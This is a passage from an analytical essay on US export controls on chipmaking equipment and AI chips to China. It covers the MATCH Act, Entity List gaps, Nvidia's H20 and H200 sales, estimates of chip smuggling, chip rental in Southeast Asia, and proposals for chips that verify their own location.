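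These figures refute the death spiral argument, but they are poor evidence about the effect of tighter controls. Patel and colleagues named China as the main reason margins rose, and said that sales there "exploded" as buyers stocked up before the loopholes closed. Closing the loopholes earlier would have stopped many of those sales. Their case has better support in a 2023 remark by Applied's finance chief, who said that machines the company could not ship to China would go to factories elsewhere. That is plausible when the machines are needed to meet world demand for chips, since other factories would have to meet it instead. It is less plausible for machines that China buys only to stockpile or to make replacements for foreign chips.

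More recent estimates suggest that ASML's loss would be substantial but survivable. The Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) put China at about 20% of ASML's sales. It cited a JPMorgan estimate that the MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk.

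Toolmakers also warn that foreign rivals will take any business US companies have to give up. Patel and colleagues partly agreed. Only Lam and Tokyo Electron can make the cryogenic etching machines needed for advanced flash memory, so a US ban on its own would give the Chinese market to Tokyo Electron. They said the US should restrict these machines jointly with its allies or use the zero threshold. For simpler machines, such as those that etch insulating layers, they expected the Chinese company AMEC to win the market whatever the US did, because Beijing subsidises Chinese toolmakers and pushes factories to buy from them. They would let Western companies keep competing in China for sales of these simpler machines while those companies still can.

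The most difficult objection to equipment bans is that they speed up China's own toolmaking. ASML has made this argument against the bill, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Patel and colleagues replied that selling machines also helps Chinese rivals. Chinese factories often set up a domestic machine beside a foreign one, run the same experiments on both, and use the foreign machine's data to calibrate the domestic one. They cited the German company Aixtron as a toolmaker that lost its market after Chinese companies copied its technology.

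Both effects are probably real. Patel and colleagues cited Beijing's growing emphasis on domestic alternatives as evidence that the controls were working, which comes close to conceding ASML's point. BIS, which also has a stake in the argument, said in 2024 that Beijing had ordered and paid Chinese companies to replace foreign technology. Their success varies by type of machine. Lithography machines appear to be among the hardest to replace, since China still buys so much from ASML and JPMorgan expects a ban to hurt ASML in 2028. A lithography ban would therefore probably constrain China for some years. None of these sources measures how much sooner China would have its own machines as a result.

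### What had become policy by December 2026

The first big changes came on 2 December 2024, five weeks after *Fab Whack-A-Mole*. According to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the new rules controlled 24 types of equipment and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies. BIS also claimed authority over specified foreign-made equipment bound for China if it contained any US-origin chips. This was a limited version of the zero threshold, and it could cover some of the machines that US companies build in Malaysia and Singapore.

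The controls had important limits, however. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) described "carve-outs for allies", and SemiAnalysis complained in 2025 that Washington was still exempting Japanese and Dutch companies. BIS's announcement does not mention SemiAnalysis, and five weeks was probably too little time for the report to have prompted such a complex package.

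To deal with shell companies, BIS then issued a rule in September 2025 extending Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. The rule could have covered unlisted companies that Huawei owns, but not neighbours with no ownership link. BIS suspended it for a year that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Senator Wyden's office said in a letter that the administration had given up the rule in negotiations with China, and warned that companies would use the delay to reorganise and avoid it.

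SemiAnalysis's call for monthly updates to the Entity List had even less effect. Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported in June that BIS had added nobody since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. A government committee had approved adding the AI company DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 others, but the Commerce Department had not published the listings. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Kessler, the head of BIS, wanted to avoid escalating tensions with China.

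CXMT therefore seems to remain off the Entity List. In May 2025, four months before SemiAnalysis's report called for the listing, a letter from Senator Schumer's office (2025) made the same request. The Pentagon has had CXMT on a separate list of Chinese military companies since January 2025, and Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026) reported in August that the company was suing to be removed. But The Next Web's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list* explained that this list blocks defence contracts and does not restrict commercial sales.

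BIS has done more about customer checks. An existing rule requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip. Morrison Foerster reported that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows the ways they can overcome that presumption. This is close to what SemiAnalysis wanted from TSMC, but it concerns logic chips and would not stop a Chinese company from stacking HBM for CXMT.

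Some of SemiAnalysis's other ideas would require BIS to have more capacity. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). A zero threshold could add many foreign sales to BIS's queue unless it refused them all.

Congress may now write tighter controls into law. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) records that members introduced the bill in the House on 2 April and that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the bill's two main provisions would ban deep-ultraviolet immersion scanners, the kind SMIC uses for its most advanced chips, from all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted in the law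 itself. The committee dropped a similar ban on cryogenic etching machines. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls on sales and servicing before Washington extended its own rules to their companies.

The bill shares much of SemiAnalysis's reasoning. Senator Pete Ricketts, one of its sponsors, said in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that Beijing "easily bypasses" restrictions on particular companies by using front companies, and that allies' rules were weaker than US rules. The sponsors' statement does not credit SemiAnalysis. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, writing the controls into law would also make them much harder for an administration to relax, for example in trade talks with Beijing.

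The first of the four drawbacks SemiAnalysis listed has already appeared. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported that Dutch MPs had written to Congress, arguing that the bill would undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect. The MATCH Act's supporters are trying to attach it to the annual defence bill and pass both before the Christmas recess, while the Dutch government is lobbying to have it taken out.

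## What does SemiAnalysis say about Nvidia's China chips, smuggling and rented computing?

Besides using Chinese chips, Chinese AI companies can buy chips that Nvidia has weakened to satisfy US rules, smuggle in banned ones, or rent chips in data centres abroad. SemiAnalysis would let Nvidia sell China weak chips but not strong ones, and would rather Chinese companies rent strong chips abroad than own them.

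### Designing chips around the rules

Nvidia got the A800 and H800 past the 2022 US export rules by slowing the links between chips. Patel and colleagues thought these chips were almost as good as the originals in real AI work.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the data-transfer test but kept the computing-power score, officially called total processing performance (TPP). It added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre of die. The controls covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They also covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 if their density was at least 1.6, and chips from 1,600 up to 2,400 if their density was at least 3.2.

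Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under these limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die of 814 mm²:

- TPP: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- Performance density: 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

If the chip had been 2% faster, its TPP would have passed 2,400, and the density limit would have fallen from 3.2 to 1.6.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 |
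| A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 900 |

Sixteen days before SemiAnalysis revealed the H20, Patel and colleagues wrote that the density rule would force Nvidia back to a chip like its 2017 V100. They were nearly right about computing power, since the V100 has a TPP of about 2,000. But the rules did not limit memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 more than four times the V100's memory bandwidth. Nvidia could also restore the full-speed links it had removed from the H800, because BIS had dropped the data-transfer test.

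### Is the H20 faster than the H100?

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported that one of the new chips, identified in the headline as the H20, was "over 20% faster than the H100" at running large language models. The H100 has 6.7 times the H20's computing power. The calculation behind the 20% figure is paywalled, but the chips' specifications explain most of the result.

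A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 GB. To generate each token (a word or part of one), the chip must read all 70 GB from memory, which takes the H20 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 20.9 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, takes the H20 about half a millisecond. Reading memory takes nearly all the time, so the H20 generates tokens 19% faster.

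The H20's advantage depends on how many requests it handles at once. A chip can read the model once for a whole batch of requests, but it must do separate arithmetic for each one. In this example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 requests, and by about 300 it is 6.7 times as fast. Real systems favour the H20 more than this example does, because a chip must also store and read data for each conversation, and the H20 has 96 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB.

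The H20 does much worse at reading prompts, where the chip can process many tokens at once. A 2,000-token prompt would take almost a second on an H20, compared with about 0.14 seconds on an H100. The H20 is weak at initial training for the same reason. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, suits it better because most of the work is generating answers for the model to learn from. Patel and colleagues made this point in September 2025 and expected H20s to speed up progress at DeepSeek and other Chinese labs.

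*The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, soon repeated the 20% figure without its qualifications. It described the H20 as 20% faster "for inference tasks" and urged BIS to block the chip. The figure is reasonable for generating text in small batches, but it doesn't apply to every part of running a model.

### Should Nvidia sell China better chips?

By September 2025 Nvidia was reportedly planning a stronger chip for China, the B30A, based on its newer Blackwell design. Patel and colleagues would accept sales of the H20 but wanted the US government not to allow sales of the B30A, which they said could have more than ten times the H20's computing power. They expected the B30A to offer half the performance of Nvidia's B300 at half the price, so a Chinese company could match a B300 by buying two.

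Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the sales keep the country dependent on American technology. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said in May that export controls gave Chinese rivals "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. Lutnick also said the US had to resume chip sales to get China to resume shipments of rare-earth materials.

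Patel and colleagues replied that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the export controls and would continue whatever Nvidia sold. They said imports would only help meet China's needs until its own factories caught up. They also denied that training a model on Nvidia's chips ties a company to them, noting that Anthropic used both Nvidia and Google chips to develop Claude 4 and ran it on Amazon's as well. But the same report said that using Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, so switching is evidently not always easy.

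If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an extra Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power without taking a customer from Huawei. The shortage of Ascends in 2026 supports SemiAnalysis on this point. Nvidia's sales could still hurt Huawei more slowly, by giving developers less reason to write software for Ascends. SemiAnalysis has since accepted a weak form of that argument for rented chips. In November 2026 Patel and colleagues listed as one benefit of renting that China is "(even slightly) less motivated" to use its own chips.

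IFP also opposed selling the B30A, arguing that large quantities of advanced chips are America's main advantage in AI. China produces more science and engineering PhDs than the US, and DeepSeek had shown that it could match US companies' efficiency.

SemiAnalysis proposed that Washington allow stronger chips only once China could ship something competitive with the H20E, a version of the H20 with more memory, in "significant volumes". It did not say how many chips that meant. It estimated that Huawei would ship 653,000 910Cs that year and said the 910C was arguably comparable to the H20E, which would mean China had already come close to meeting this condition. SemiAnalysis argued that Huawei would soon run out of HBM, but Epoch AI's much higher estimate of Huawei's 2026 output weakens that argument.

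### Washington allows the H200, and Beijing limits it

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 and other chips with similar memory or link bandwidth, which the 2023 rules had not restricted. In July it said it would grant those licences. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's computing power and 20% more memory bandwidth, so the decision went far beyond what SemiAnalysis had recommended three months earlier.

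BIS set the terms in a rule of 13 January 2026. The rule applies to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s, according to *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher. An outside laboratory must test the chips. The H200 is well within both limits. The chips must also have been on sale in the United States by the date of the rule, which appears to exclude a China-only design like the B30A.

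Exporters must identify the final users and prevent unauthorised remote access. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned that checking how a buyer in China uses its chips is "structurally very difficult", because companies can move the chips after import or hide behind shell companies. SemiAnalysis had made the same objection to selling chipmaking machines.

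Few H200s have reached China so far. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). A month later, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside mainland China to help domestic chipmakers.

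Grunewald estimated in November, in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since Washington allowed the sales. That is a fifth of the allowance for ByteDance and Tencent alone, and the chips' combined computing power is less than 5% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. According to Open Magazine's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles To $115.8 Billion In Q3* (2026), Nvidia's latest revenue forecast excludes data-centre computing sales to China.

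These events partly vindicate SemiAnalysis's reading of Chinese demand. When Chinese companies appeared to lose interest in the H20 in September 2025, Patel and colleagues didn't believe it. They thought the government was pressing companies not to buy and would relent as soon as Huawei ran out of HBM. They also raised the possibility that this was "orchestrated brinkmanship" to win approval for a stronger chip.

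Beijing's pressure on companies not to buy looks real, because it is still holding back companies that have US permission. The theory that Beijing was bluffing to get better chips looks weaker. China did get access to a stronger chip three months later, but a government that had been bluffing would presumably have let companies buy it in bulk. Beijing might be holding out for Blackwell, though the delivery figures don't show that. The quick reversal SemiAnalysis predicted has not happened either, since Beijing let in only small batches of H200s during a severe shortage of Ascends.

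Beijing's limits on Nvidia's chips weaken arguments on both sides of the debate over sales. Nvidia cannot make China dependent on chips that Beijing won't let in, which supports SemiAnalysis's view that China will pursue self-sufficiency regardless of sales. But they have also so far prevented the large increase in Chinese computing power that SemiAnalysis feared from sales of stronger chips.

### How many banned chips reach China?

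SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. It believed about 10,000 of them were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s. Only the H100s would have been illegal to ship to China when Nvidia sold them, so the 50,000 total is not an estimate of smuggled chips. Later that year, Patel and colleagues expected smugglers to bring in "meaningful volumes of H100 and low volumes of B200", a Blackwell chip.

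Allegations of diverted chips add up to the computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of what was actually smuggled is higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the world's AI computing power, because it includes undetected smuggling. Undetected smuggling is hard to estimate, and Epoch AI is also unsure how many of the allegedly diverted chips ended up in China. At the upper end of its range, most of China's AI computing power at the time would have been smuggled.

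SemiAnalysis's November 2026 figure of more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips is probably higher still. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted it to as many as 1.5 million chips, or 1 kW each. An H100 needs closer to 1.4 kW including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 GW would be about a million H100s. That could be consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, since SemiAnalysis's figure covers most of another year, but only if smuggling continued at a fast pace in 2026.

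The trade statistics that Nanos and colleagues published in December support only part of the claim. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of that gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it is first shipped. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures.

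Price is the stronger evidence. Servers entering China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers, and the average jumped in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade that year at about $11 billion or more. At $400,000 per server, with eight AI chips in each, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would need roughly 0.3 GW. Some of the money must have bought ordinary servers, and some may have bought licensed H200s. So even on generous assumptions, the statistics cover about a fifth of the 1.5 GW, and the rest depends on SemiAnalysis's private data. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but give no figures for them in the free text.

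They also cited a report that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, as a sign that Nvidia knew the shipments were risky. But Nvidia may simply have been complying with the BIS rule of 19 November, which introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

### Why SemiAnalysis prefers renting

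Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips instead of importing them. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that ByteDance could rent top Blackwell chips from Oracle and Google, and that it had trained its Seed models in the United States on an American cloud. Malaysia had become a huge market for Nvidia, partly because of such rentals.

SemiAnalysis prefers renting computing to Chinese companies over selling them chips, mainly because the United States can cut off rented access. It also thinks inspectors can check chips in Malaysia much more easily than in China. Patel and colleagues added in their November 2026 report that American companies earn the profits and that the US can monitor what Chinese labs are doing.

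SemiAnalysis conceded in 2025 that a Chinese company can still train an advanced model on rented chips, and could use them to run AI applications that take customers from American ones. Washington can stop the next training run by cutting off access to the chips, but this has limited value because the company keeps the model it has already trained. Renting cannot fully replace chips in China, because Beijing won't allow large amounts of Chinese data to leave the country.

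Chips in Southeast Asia can also go missing. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and others, reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them. According to Grunewald, Nvidia could find only about 86,000 when it audited the company in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But Nvidia had given US officials a list of eight data-centre operators it had checked, and two of them denied holding any Megaspeed servers.

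Inspections are also open to fraud. An investigation by The Information, quoted in Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee, found that smugglers warned of an inspection had copied serial numbers from servers already sent to China onto other machines. Malaysia may be easier to inspect than China, but inspectors still need to identify the actual chips.

Washington has rejected much of SemiAnalysis's case for renting. Morrison Foerster reported that the November rule requires data centres to have a licence for advanced chips they use to provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of SemiAnalysis's December report, gave 17 February 2027 as the deadline for getting a licence or ending access. It also cited SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or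 cancelled since the rule.

A week before the rule came out, Patel and colleagues had criticised the Remote Access Security Act, a bill with a similar aim that had passed the House. They preferred the MATCH Act's equipment controls and something like the Biden administration's "diffusion" rule of January 2025, which would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries. The diffusion rule would have restricted the Malaysian data centres where Chinese companies rent, but SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* predicted that large American cloud companies would take over much of the affected business. Criticising the bill and favouring a diffusion-style rule are consistent if the goal is for Chinese companies to rent from American clouds rather than from little-known companies like Megaspeed.

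### Can chips report where they are?

Some members of Congress want AI chips to verify their location, which would help address both smuggling and chip rental. Patel and colleagues dismissed such methods as "technically intractable and easy to bypass", but they don't explain why in the free part of their report.

In 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a way to check a chip's location that is harder to fool than GPS or an internet address. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed up the signal, which travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. A chip in Johor could answer a server in Singapore in that time, but one in Shenzhen, about 2,600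 km away, could not.

The method could still fail if someone extracts the key from a chip and uses it on another machine near the server. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. The authorities would then know that it had stopped responding, but not where it had gone. Supporters consider even this useful, because inspectors could concentrate on the owners of unresponsive chips. SemiAnalysis may be right that determined smugglers would find a way around the system, but they would have to do more than copy a serial number.
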